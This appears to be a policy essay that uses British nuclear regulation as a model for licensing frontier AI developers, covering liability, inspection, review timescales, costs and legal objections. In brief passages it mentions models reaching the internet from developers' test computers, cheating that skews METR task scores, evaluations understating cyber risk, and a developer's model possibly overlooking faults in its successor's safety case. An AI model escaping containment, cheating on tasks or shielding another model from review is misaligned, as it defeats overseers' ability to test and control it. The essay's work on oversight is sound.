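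In October 2025 OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance cover for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which cites the Financial Times. That is less than a third of the $1 billion in damage that OpenAI uses as a threshold for systemic risk. The company was considering setting aside investors' money instead. British nuclear law would allow this in principle, because it permits "other means" of paying. The regulator would have to make sure that the developer couldn't spend the reserve on computers.

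Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might be more than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. The statement is plausible, given how little cover OpenAI had obtained, although companies tend to describe every conceivable danger in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

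Insurance is more promising for smaller losses. If an agent makes an unauthorised payment or breaks into a supplier's computers, somebody can add up the damage, and insurers will see enough cases to learn from them. A licence could require cover for losses up to $1 billion, as long as insurers would sell it or the developer could set the money aside. A higher requirement might unintentionally act as a ban, because a developer that couldn't find an insurer would lose its licence however safe its models were.

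### Losses larger than any cover

A company can't lose more than it has, so it has too little reason to prevent losses larger than that. Suppose a precaution would reduce the yearly chance of a $1 trillion accident from 1% to 0.5%. On average it would save society $5 billion a year, but a company worth $100 billion would save only $500 million. The company would therefore reject the precaution if it cost $1 billion a year, even though the public would gain five times as much. The company still wants to avoid bankruptcy, but it has no financial reason to care how far the damage exceeds its own value. Reddy overstates this by arguing that extra safety spending brings such a company no benefit at all.

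A legal cap on liability makes the problem worse. With a cap of $10 billion, the same precaution would save the company only $50 million a year. The weaker incentive is tolerable in nuclear law because the licence separately requires the operator to take every reasonably practicable precaution. A legislature that copied the cap but not the licence would remove much of the developers' financial reason for care without replacing it.

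Sharing the cost among developers would raise more money, but probably not enough. If eight developers each owed up to $10 billion after an accident at any of them, together they would pay at most $80 billion, or 8% of a $1 trillion loss. The government would have to pay the rest or leave victims without compensation. Reddy favours a government guarantee for disasters on the scale of an engineered pandemic. This would compensate more victims, but unless the government charged for the guarantee, taxpayers would subsidise the riskiest developers.

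No fund could compensate people for a catastrophe that killed most of them. An October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams argues that only regulation in advance can deal with this kind of harm. It calls for a federal licence that any frontier developer would need before selling shares to the public. The licence would require independent testing, insurance and compensation funds "scaled to plausible harms", and a power to pause work that no computing contract could override. The call for funds of that size is hard to reconcile with the article's argument, unless "plausible" excludes the worst cases. The power to pause is more useful, because it could prevent a loss that nobody could pay for.

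The article also proposes making executives personally liable if they certify a model as safe without due care or override safety findings. Neither the company nor its insurers could pay on their behalf. British prosecutors can already charge a director or manager of a nuclear company who consented to a health and safety offence or whose neglect led to it, and a court can disqualify a convicted person from running companies. Personal liability would give executives a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on the company's wealth. It might also make them reluctant to put doubts in writing, so the law should treat a manager who reports a problem promptly more leniently than one who hides it.

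## Inspection and the speed of capability change

The value of a licence that mostly demands "adequate" arrangements depends on how well inspectors judge what is adequate. To judge a company's arrangements for cooling a tank, an inspector has to know how cooling systems fail and what other companies do about it. Inspectors of AI developers would also have to reach their judgements before the technology changed.

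### What inspectors do between permissions

The Institute for Government's *Office for Nuclear Regulation* explains that ONR combines licensing, inspection, formal enforcement and persuasion. ONR uses persuasion for matters that are hard to regulate, such as leadership and safety culture. An inspector cannot order managers to welcome bad news, for example, but can keep asking them on regular visits why a problem took six weeks to reach them.

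ONR also gives each site a level of attention: routine, enhanced or significantly enhanced. In the year to March 2026, it returned the naval dockyard at Devonport to routine and moved the Hartlepool power station to significantly enhanced, according to ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). At Sellafield, ONR had required the company to achieve seven outcomes in cyber security. After checking them in November 2025, ONR lowered its level of attention to cyber security there by one step and agreed five more outcomes for the next two years.

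An AI regulator could also inspect developers with worse safety records more often. If a model had twice reached the internet from a developer's test computers, inspectors could visit every week until the developer had fixed the cause, while visiting a more careful competitor once a quarter.

Poor inspectors may accept a well-written but weak safety case, or demand expensive precautions against trivial risks. *Corporate Plan 2026/27* (ONR, 2026) lists both errors among ONR's strategic risks, warning that ONR could spend its effort on work with little impact while more serious risks go unaddressed.

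### Extra tests under condition 29

Under condition 28 in the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) handbook, a licensee must test its plant regularly, following a written schedule. A qualified person signs a report of each test and must tell the licensee at once if the plant may be unsafe. Under condition 29, ONR can add tests after consulting the licensee, even if the licensee disagrees. The licensee must send ONR the results as soon as practicable. The condition doesn't require ONR to show that anything is wrong, so an inspector's doubt can be enough reason to order a test.

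This power would be especially useful for AI because test results depend so much on the effort behind them. In July 2026 AISI warned that people should always interpret estimates of a model's cyber risk in light of the computing budget used to produce them. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI's conclusion that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

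Suppose a developer spends $50 on computing for each of 40 hacking tasks and its model solves three. A regulator with a power like condition 29 could require the developer to repeat the test with $5,000 for each task. If the model then solved 15, the first score would have been low mainly because the budget was too small.

Three changes to the nuclear wording would help. Condition 29 requires only the results, but an AI regulator would also need the full record of what the model did. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 depending on how it scored cheating, which a single score would not have shown. The regulator should also be able to specify the computing budget, the tools and the version of the model, including one without its safeguards. Finally, condition 29 doesn't stop the plant during the test, so the regulator would have to combine it with a hold point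 or a shutdown order if waiting for the result might be dangerous.

### Staff, money and legal powers

ONR employed the equivalent of 658 full-time staff on average in 2025/26 and spent £105.7 million. It does most of its technical work itself. It spent £76.5 million on staff and £3.6 million on outside technical support, less than half of what it had budgeted for that support. Its budget for 2026/27 is £110.8 million.

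The nuclear industry provided £98.5 million of ONR's £105.5 million income in 2025/26. A government grant of £4.6 million helped cover work that ONR may not charge for, such as fire safety. A licensee can't choose or dismiss its inspectors, so it has much less influence over ONR than an ordinary client has over a consultant.

The table compares ONR with the two government bodies that test frontier AI models in Britain and the United States. The American body was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

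| | ONR | UK AI Security Institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 658 | Over 100 technical staff, plus others | At ONR's average cost, its budget would pay for about 100 |
| Money per year | £105.7 million spent | £66 million | $15 million |
| Main source | Charges to the industry | Government | Government |
| Access | Required by law | Voluntary, before release | Voluntary agreements |
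| Power to stop work | Yes | No | No |

ONR has about 18 staff for each of Britain's 36 licensed sites, though many of them work on transport, security or administration. AISI already has a similar number of technical staff for each frontier developer, assuming there are between five and ten. It also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing resources. Britain therefore has much of the expertise an AI inspectorate would need, and mainly lacks the legal powers. AISI tests models with developers' consent, and couldn't compel a developer to allow testing if it stopped cooperating.

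The American centre has less of both. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. In 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says these built on earlier partnerships, which the centre had renegotiated to follow the commerce secretary's directives.

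The think tank IFP puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million and considers it too small. Representative Jay Obernolte, who has proposed a law to make the centre permanent, thinks it needs nearly $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that Congress hasn't written the centre's responsibilities into law, so more money alone might not give it the authority to do its job.

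Events in 2026 showed how exposed such a body is. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials to ask about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its test findings. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information summarised in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. One official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The centre must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, a task that fits badly with inspection.

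Recruitment would be difficult in either country. Median pay at ONR was £87,184 in 2025/26, and frontier developers can offer several times as much. ONR runs retention schemes for scarce skills and lists a lack of the right skills as a strategic risk. Charging the developers would help. If six of them split AISI's £66 million equally, each would pay £11 million a year, a small fraction of a research budget of more than $1 billion.

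### Inspectors, auditors and peers

A regulator doesn't have to employ every expert itself. It can require developers to hire private auditors, or encourage them to review one another.

Only government inspectors can use the state's legal powers, and they don't depend on any developer for business. Their knowledge may fall behind, though, because they don't build models. A private audit firm can pay market salaries and learn from many clients, but it may go easy on a client that can replace it next year. A competitor's engineers know best where a developer is likely to cut corners because they have faced the same temptations, but they are also the people the developer least wants to show its methods to.

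The American nuclear industry has used peer review since 1979, when operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the accident at Three Mile Island. In the Los Angeles Times in September 2026, David Victor, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, recommended the institute as a model for AI. He sits on its independent advisory board but isn't an employee.

Victor explains that experts from each company inspect the others' plants through an institute separate from all of them. He distinguishes between learning about new risks and teaching companies how to avoid them, which is the regulatory function the institute performs, and imposing binding rules and penalties, which is the other function of regulation. He credits the institute with making the industry safer and more profitable, and says a global version now helps review nearly every reactor in the world.

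Victor thinks this worked because the industry supplied the best experts, and that review by people who don't know what to look for "can be worse than nothing". AI companies would be reluctant to lend their key engineers or reveal their secrets, but he argues that enough leading engineers worry about AI safety to staff a permanent review body, provided it pays them well. He would start with the few big companies working in the United States, since they control most of the frontier market.

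Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath, makes a similar proposal in Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. He suggests that AI developers evaluate one another's models before deployment, agree on red lines and let independent third parties audit compliance. He argues that competitors might cooperate because a loss of public support also hurts companies that have done nothing wrong. This happened to nuclear operators in the United States, where public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979.

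Neither article gives accident figures or estimates what would have happened without the institute. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was inspecting the same plants throughout, so the improvement in safety can't all be due to peer review. Bhardwaj accepts that private coordination works only within a wider system of public authority, and that it can otherwise become a cartel or a publicity exercise. Victor is more worried that the American government can no longer intervene credibly. If he is right, the threat of government intervention that usually makes self-regulation work is missing.

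Peer review would fit a licence best as a source of advice. Under its arrangements, a developer could have engineers from two other companies examine its plans for containing a model, and the regulator could read their report. The developer could show the engineers how its test computers connect to the internet without revealing its training methods. Reviewing those connections alone might have prevented some of the incidents of 2026, because several developers made much the same mistake.

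### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Developers have proposed a fourth arrangement, which combines features of the other three. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first step it proposes is to place outside evaluators within AI companies. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* reports that Anthropic committed to this step on its own and that Altman pledged OpenAI would match it.

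Evaluators who work inside a company could notice what a visitor would miss, such as a test that staff quietly dropped from the schedule. Victor compares their role to the nuclear institute's, but says it lacks the "needed independence". How serious this is depends on the terms. If the developer can choose the evaluators, end their contract and edit their reports, they are in effect consultants. They are much closer to nuclear inspectors, even if the developer pays them, when a regulator appoints them and they can report to it without the developer's permission. Schuett and colleagues had already suggested that regulators might station their own staff in developers' offices.

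On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed what the White House called an Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit listed the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

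Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force days later, after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Four officials lead it, and it has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). One of the four, Scott Kupor, said in an interview that the government wouldn't just "wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". He suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still check compliance and take enforcement action (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*).

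Under that arrangement, a board might learn that a safeguard had failed and the government might not hear of it until somebody asked. Condition 13 avoids the delay by requiring the licensee to send the regulator the safety committee's records within 14 days. Kupor also wants developers to notify the government of problems, but for enforcement he points to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility, which mostly apply after somebody has suffered harm.

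Illinois and California have turned to legislation on AI audits. A statute can oblige a developer to open its records to an auditor, but the accord can't. Under a licence, the regulator should also approve the auditor, receive the report at the same time as the board, and be able to order a second audit. Inspectors would still be needed, because somebody in government has to be able to tell a good audit from a bad one.

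### How far the frontier moves during a review

Even excellent inspectors need time to complete a review. If the capability of the best models doubles every *D* months and a review takes *T* months, capability grows by a factor of 2 to the power *T*/*D* during the review.

METR's time horizons provide one estimate of *D*. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the length of task the leading models could complete had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. AISI and Anthropic later estimated a doubling time of about four months. The table shows the growth during reviews of different lengths.

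| Length of review | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 1.2 times | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 12 months | 16 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 2 years | 256 | 64 | 11 |

The calculation measures capability by task length. A model that can do tasks eight times as long might have crossed several dangerous thresholds or none. The calculation also assumes that the trend continues, which is difficult to check because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

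Growth looks steadier on Epoch AI's capability index, which has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the frontier gains about 3.5 points during a three-month review and 14 during a twelve-month one. The twelve-month gain is well above the average gap between the best open and closed models, which was 8 points.

Epoch AI also found that the leading model changed about every seven weeks. If the regulator reviewed only the models that took the lead, it would have about two under review at any time if each review took three months, and seven or eight if each took twelve. The real number would be higher, because developers also release models that never lead.

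Nuclear reviews can take much longer. ONR examines a new reactor design before anyone proposes to build it on a particular British site. Its assessment of the Chinese HPR1000 design lasted from January 2017 to February 2022. If AI models improved twofold every four months, they would improve more than 30,000-fold in five years, though this figure mainly illustrates the gap between the two timescales. Britain and the United States now plan to accept parts of each other's assessments, aiming to cut ONR's share of the work to about two years.

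Five years is tolerable for a reactor that may run for 60, since it is about 8% of the reactor's working life. For an AI model that is replaced after a year, the same share is one month.

A model under review doesn't become more capable unless the developer changes it or new tools extend what it can do. If testers show in January that it can't plan a cyberattack, that finding may still hold in December. By then, though, other models may have overtaken it, so releasing it would add less danger than it would have in January. The greater danger may be a much more capable successor, which the developer's own staff could already be using while the regulator is still reviewing the old model for release. This is a strong reason to require consent for internal deployment as well.

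### Reviewing earlier, faster or more often

Inspectors with continuous access can do much of their work before the model is finished. Suppose a full review takes 12 months, and they can complete nine months of the work while the developer is still preparing and training the model. Only three months of review remain once the model is finished, and the frontier grows by a factor of 1.7 in that time, compared with a factor of 8 over a full 12 months.

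Inspectors can't do all their work early, because a test of a half-trained model may be a poor guide to the finished one. It makes sense to examine the security, the staff and the test methods early, and leave the tests of dangerous capabilities until last. With continuous access, inspectors who share an office with the developer's staff for years may start to see problems as the staff do, so the regulator should rotate its inspectors.

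Advance review of plans can make the final decision faster still, as it did for the reactor base at Hinkley Point C. But an engineer's drawing describes the finished base much more accurately than a developer's forecast describes a finished model.

The regulator could allow for this by making the length of the final review depend on the forecast. The review would take three weeks if a model's test results matched the developer's prediction and three months if they didn't. If one model in four failed to match, the average wait would be about five and a half weeks. Developers might respond by predicting every conceivable ability to avoid the longer review. The regulator would have to require safeguards for every ability they predicted, so that exaggerating would cost them money.

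Permissions that expire limit how long an old judgement can stay in force. ONR used them at Hunterston B. An AI regulator could set the period by deciding how out of date its evidence may become. If it rejects evidence from when the frontier was less than a quarter as capable as it is now, and capability doubles every four months, its evidence can be at most eight months old.

If evidence expires after eight months and inspectors collect it at the start of a three-month review, the permission can last five months. If the review takes 12 months, the evidence is already four months out of date when the regulator grants permission. Expiry therefore works only if reviews are fast or inspectors do the testing late in the review. It also adds work, since a model on the market for 15 months would need an initial review and two renewals. A renewal should usually be quicker, because inspectors need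 to check only what has changed in the model's tools, its users and the methods of attack.

The regulator might also use AI to read safety cases and test records faster. ONR has already given all its staff an AI assistant. A regulator of AI developers would need to be careful about whose model it used, because a developer's model might overlook faults in the safety case for its own successor.

The last possibility is to slow development until reviewers can keep up. To keep the frontier from more than doubling during a 12-month review, developers would have to advance it at a third of its present speed. With three-month reviews, the present speed would already be slow enough, so faster reviews reduce the need for a slowdown. Licensing could slow development without any agreement on pace. If a developer needed consent before each large training run, and the regulator gave it only after reviewing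 the previous model, the doubling time would depend partly on how long the regulator's reviews took.

Amodei's essay went further and called for the industry to coordinate its pace and for governments to cooperate globally. Kupor objected that there is "no magical kill switch", because slowing down at home wouldn't stop other countries from advancing. If unlicensed developers are only four to eight months behind, his objection is much stronger against a twelve-month review than a three-month one.

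## Cost, competition and legal objections

Slow reviews also cost money. Britain investigated its nuclear regulation in 2025 because its reactors had become so expensive, and the investigation found faults that an AI regulator could easily repeat.

### What the British review found

The Prime Minister announced a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce in February 2025. The economist John Fingleton, who had run the Office of Fair Trading, led it, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*.

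The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) viewed the basic model favourably in its interim report. Respondents to its call for evidence praised goal-based regulation for adapting to new technology. They regarded British regulators as experts, and foreign customers see the regulators' approval as a mark of quality. The industry's safety record was consistently better than those of other high-hazard industries.

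The final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), was much harsher about how the system works in practice. It called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and described regulation as central to the industry's decline. Its main complaint is that the duty to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable" keeps raising the standard. An operator goes further than the law requires, regulators come to regard the result as good practice, and the next plant has to match it.

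Fingleton's clearest example is radiation doses. Official guidance treats a yearly risk of death of one in a million as broadly acceptable for a member of the public. Under the standard model of radiation risk, a dose of one sievert adds five percentage points to a person's risk of dying of cancer, so a dose of 0.02 millisieverts a year carries that one-in-a-million risk. A transatlantic flight delivers about four times as much, and the average person in Britain receives more than 100 times as much in a year from all sources. ONR's inspectors are meant to use the 0.02 millisievert level only to decide when to stop asking for improvements, but Fingleton found that companies and regulators treat it as a target. In 2006 the regulator lowered some of its dose levels because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the danger had hardly changed.

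Two other examples come from ONR's assessment of a Japanese reactor design, the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. Some inspectors objected to the position of the pool for used fuel, citing a 30-centimetre limit on lifting at Sizewell B, a very different kind of reactor. One alternative would have needed a ramp 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after the company had spent significant time and money responding to the objection. The designers also added expensive air filters, which reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

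Operators rarely resist such demands. They worry about delay and about their reputation with the regulator, and many are near-monopolies with little financial reason to cut costs. One told the taskforce that it had rejected a faster manufacturing method partly because the regulator wouldn't have liked it, but the regulator said nobody had asked. The Atomic Weapons Establishment did argue for less elaborate earthquake protection at a new facility, and saved about £94 million and nine months.

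Fingleton also found that safety cases had become so long and technical that they might no longer serve their purpose. Operators and regulators both hire consultants to deal with them, and the consultants have little reason to simplify them.

These examples show that excessive caution happens, but not how often. The taskforce wanted people to speak openly, so it doesn't identify the responses behind its case studies. This makes it hard for outsiders to check the regulator's side of each case. The government had also asked the taskforce to find ways of building faster and more cheaply.

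AI developers would probably resist a regulator more than nuclear operators do, since they compete fiercely and lose sales during a delay. Requirements could still ratchet up. If one developer ran 30 safety tests and the regulator then expected 30 from everyone, each new test would become permanent, even after it stopped revealing anything. The regulator would need a routine way to drop such tests.

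### Costs that licensing did not cause

Much of the review is unrelated to the site licence. The table groups some of the review's examples by cause, and its last column is an inference about AI.

| Example | Cause | Would AI licensing repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute over the fuel pool | ONR's safety assessment, in a voluntary review before licensing | Yes, if inspectors imposed one developer's methods on another |
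| Removal of asbestos at Winfrith | Separate asbestos rules | Only if several regulators covered the same work |
| Wildlife assessments | Environmental law | No, though data centres may need them |
| Long preparation of applications to build | Planning law | No, though data centres may face it |
| Lost skills after Sizewell B | 22 years before work began on another power station | No |

The Winfrith case shows how easily these causes get mixed up. A contractor with an asbestos licence had been clearing a closed reactor for four years. After a change of regulators, the site's operator had to get an asbestos licence too, although the work stayed the same. The resulting 12-month delay cost about £8.5 million, but no nuclear licence condition caused it.

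The taskforce's interim report cites growing evidence that some countries build nuclear projects for roughly half the British cost. It attributes part of the difference to better engineering, skilled labour and supply chains, and says more efficient regulation "may" explain a substantial part, but it doesn't calculate the share. The cheaper countries also license their reactors, so even a precise figure would measure the extra cost of inefficient licensing rather than the full cost of licensing.

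### What the government is changing

*Building our nuclear nation*, published on 13 March 2026, sets out how the UK government plans to implement all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations by the end of 2027, if Parliament's timetable allows. The reforms keep the site licence and the goal-based approach. They mainly change who settles disputes and how much caution is enough.

Fingleton proposed a Commission for Nuclear Regulation with five full-time members. It would have the final say on major decisions about safety, security, planning and the environment, while ONR continued to enforce the rules at existing plants. The government describes a body that resolves disagreements between regulators, which sounds like a narrower role. Until the commission exists, ONR acts as the single point of contact when a major project involves several regulators.

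At present, a nuclear operator must take a safety precaution unless its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. According to Fingleton, operators must in practice spend up to ten times the value of the benefit when a risk is at the highest level ONR normally accepts, and up to the value of the benefit when the risk is very low. Fingleton wanted to replace the test with a broader test of proportionality. The government has promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, and has asked an expert panel to clarify which risks are tolerable. It isn't changing the legal dose limits.

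ONR has started revising its guidance on licensing and technical assessments, but has not yet published the final version of its Safety Assessment Principles. *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, an August 2026 post on the barristers' blog 39 Essex Chambers, judged that none of ONR's changes so far amounted to a "radical reset". It expected that some risks that would now stop a licence application might become acceptable, and warned against losing appropriate caution altogether. It's too early to know whether the reforms will save money or weaken safety.

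### Protection for incumbents

Critics of AI licensing worry that large companies can afford it and small ones can't. If compliance cost $30 million a year, it would take up 3% of a $1 billion research budget but 30% of a $100 million one. The usual answer is to exempt companies below a high threshold, which works for direct costs. A company just over a $1 billion threshold would pay about 3% of its budget, much like its established rivals.

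Inexperience may be a bigger barrier. Fingleton reports that the complexity of nuclear regulation can deter new companies, and that some newcomers fear damaging their reputation if they challenge a regulator. This evidence is testimony from nuclear companies rather than a count of companies that stayed out of the market. Established AI developers would already know the inspectors and have shaped their views of good practice. A regulator could reduce this advantage by publishing the safety cases it accepts, with secret parts removed, and by giving newcomers early advice.

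### Capture by the industry

A regulator may also come to serve the companies it supervises. The British review mostly criticised ONR for the opposite fault, asking too much of them. But even without going easy on safety, regulators and operators can both be comfortable with ever more precautions, which electricity customers and taxpayers pay for.

The reforms could push ONR in the other direction, because the UK government plans to give it a legal objective to further national security, climate and growth goals. An elected government is entitled to set such priorities, but a similar duty would be riskier for an AI regulator, because a developer can claim that almost any new model will help the economy. Some people who gave evidence to Fingleton worried that ONR would be less independent if it answered to a department that promotes nuclear power. He did not recommend which department should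 oversee it.

Fingleton wants ONR to assign an internal challenger from outside the project team to question decisions that look too cautious. An AI regulator could easily adapt this idea by appointing two challengers for each major decision, one to argue that it was too strict and one to argue that it was too lenient, and publishing both opinions with the decision.

### Dean Ball on a single licensing body

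The fear of government control is harder to answer. Ball wrote *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* in April 2026, after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability. He accepted that doing nothing was unlikely to work, but rejected both nationalisation and licensing in the style of the US Food and Drug Administration. He struggled to imagine how one body could deal with every risk of a general-purpose technology. He also argued that the AI industry and its opponents would both put political pressure on that body, and that licensing would concentrate too much power over a technology that companies throughout the economy need.

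Ball's point about scope is the weakest. A licence could cover a few extreme dangers and leave everything else to ordinary law. ONR, for example, doesn't decide who may buy a reactor's electricity or what they do with it. Ball himself wants developers to disclose information about a short list of serious risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a licensing statute could start with the same list.

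Ball's worry about power is more serious. An official who can delay a new model could use that power against a developer that had criticised the government. The law could reduce the danger by limiting the grounds for refusal, requiring published reasons and giving the developer a quick appeal. The British licence is a poor model for appeals, because a company that ONR refuses has no statutory right to one. But officials can hold such power even without a licensing statute. Two months after Ball's article, the American government was holding back models without a published standard.

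Ball's alternative combines a national transparency rule, specialised government testing and a network of private organisations that check developers' safety claims. He names METR and Apollo Research as early examples. This would spread power more widely and use scarce experts well. In the article, Ball doesn't explain what would happen if these organisations found that a developer's safeguards didn't work.

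Fingleton's evidence also counts somewhat against dividing oversight among several bodies. As many as six regulators can oversee a single defence project, and nobody has authority to settle their disagreements. Private checkers that only gave advice wouldn't cause such deadlock, but they couldn't stop a dangerous release either. Somebody would still need the power to decide, and the main question is how tightly the law should limit that power.

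### Moving work abroad

An AI developer could move to another country to avoid strict rules, whereas a reactor has to stay in the country that licenses it. Ball estimates that foreigners make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier companies, which means that many of the most valuable workers have already moved to another country once.

Moving abroad wouldn't help a developer that still needed a licence to sell in the country it had left, although the developer might give up that market if it were small. Moving is also expensive for a company with long contracts for computing power, so modest compliance costs probably wouldn't drive it away, but repeated, unpredictable licence refusals might.

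Nuclear experience offers little evidence on whether licensing would lead AI developers to relocate. Several British nuclear projects collapsed early, but they were cancelled rather than moved abroad. There is more useful evidence on duplicated testing. British regulators rarely recognise foreign decisions, so companies often have to repeat tests on components that other countries have used safely for years. AI regulators could agree from the start to share test records, while each still made its own decision on release. A developer would then have less to gain by avoiding any one country, and approval from a respected regulator might help it find customers abroad.

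### American constitutional law

A licensing law in the United States would also have to withstand challenges in court. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines the likely ones. Mark and Scher favour restrictions on dangerous models and want lawmakers to write them so that judges will uphold them.

The First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge freedom of speech, and courts might treat parts of AI development as speech. The main precedent concerns Snuffle, an encryption program that Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish in the 1990s. The government classed such software with weapons and required a licence. A district court agreed with Bernstein that the program's source code was speech. Mark and Scher say the appeals court didn't extend this protection to object code, which instructs a machine and doesn't communicate with people. They expect similar reasoning to protect a model's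 algorithms but not its weights. But the case isn't binding, and in 2025 they called it an open question whether the First Amendment protects AI development.

Mark and Scher's analysis also depends on the kind of restriction. A "prior restraint" stops speech before it happens. In the classic form, the government forbids someone to publish particular information. Courts presume that this is unconstitutional, so the government has to show that publication would pose a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. An administrative prior restraint requires speakers to get permission under a general procedure, and courts are more willing to accept it if the procedure contains safeguards. Mark and Scher think that model licensing would be an administrative prior restraint, if it restrained speech at all.

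The best-known safeguards for licensing speech come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court held that a film censor must either approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed period. The censor must also prove that the law doesn't protect the film, and the court must decide promptly. A nuclear site licence puts the burden of proof on the company. If judges treated a model's release like a film and applied *Freedman* in full, the government would have to prove the danger itself, and a licence built around safety cases would be hard to defend. It would be much easier to defend if judges agreed that model weights aren't speech.

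These rules also limit what a licence could cover. Mark and Scher discuss a separate scheme to classify sensitive AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act allows for nuclear research. They expect courts to treat this as a classic prior restraint. A licence condition requiring consent before staff publish a new training method would therefore be more vulnerable to legal challenge than one requiring consent before the company releases a model trained with it.

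Some consider administrative law the largest obstacle to licensing. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance, so an executive order would be a weak basis for a permanent scheme. Even with a new statute, federal rulemaking may be too slow for AI. License conditions that set goals would help, because a developer could change how it meets them without waiting for a new federal rule.

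Mark and Scher are less worried about due process, the right to fair treatment before the government takes something away, but they advise the regulator to state exactly what a developer is entitled to and from when. For example, the rules should make clear whether passing every required test entitles a developer to release a model or only to a prompt decision.

### Delayed benefits and irreparable harm

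The benefits of these safeguards have to justify the expense and delay they cause, and the harm from delay is easier to measure. Fingleton calculates that one reactor at Hinkley Point C could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas, so a year's delay means another year of those emissions. Pinsent Masons reports the review's claim that reform would also lower energy bills and save billions in decommissioning, but these are forecasts.

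AI developers can estimate the sales they lose when licensing delays a new model, but the loss to everyone else is harder to estimate. Customers can usually keep using the previous model, so they lose only the improvement. That could still matter a great deal if the new model would have helped researchers find a treatment sooner.

The best evidence for caution comes from medicine. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid drug after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not whether it was poisonous. It killed more than 100 people, as *Certified Safe* recounts. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and gave officials 60 days to refuse it. In the early 1960s an American official turned down thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects. The United States had 17 cases, and most of the harm occurred in other countries. Congress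 then extended the review period to 180 days. This history shows that waiting can prevent harm that compensation could not undo, but it doesn't account for the patients who suffered while officials examined drugs that turned out to be safe.

A cost-benefit calculation for AI has to rely on guesses. Suppose that a three-month review costs society $5 billion in delayed benefits, and that the model could cause an accident costing $1 trillion. The review is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of that accident by more than half a percentage point. If the worst accident would cost $50 billion, the review has to reduce the chance by more than ten percentage points. Nobody can measure a model's risk precisely enough to detect a change of half a point. The calculation still suggests reserving long reviews for models that could cause extreme harm, because even a thorough review of a less dangerous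 model would probably cost more than it saved.

ONR can't count a reactor's climate benefits when it decides a particular case. Fingleton thinks the government should take them into account when it defines tolerable risk for the whole industry, but the UK government intends to go further and let ONR consider such benefits itself. Fingleton's approach would suit AI better. Elected politicians would decide in public how much risk to accept in return for the benefits of AI, and the regulator would apply that standard to each model. If the regulator weighed the benefits itself, a developer could argue in every application that its model's potential to help cure diseases outweighed any danger found in testing.
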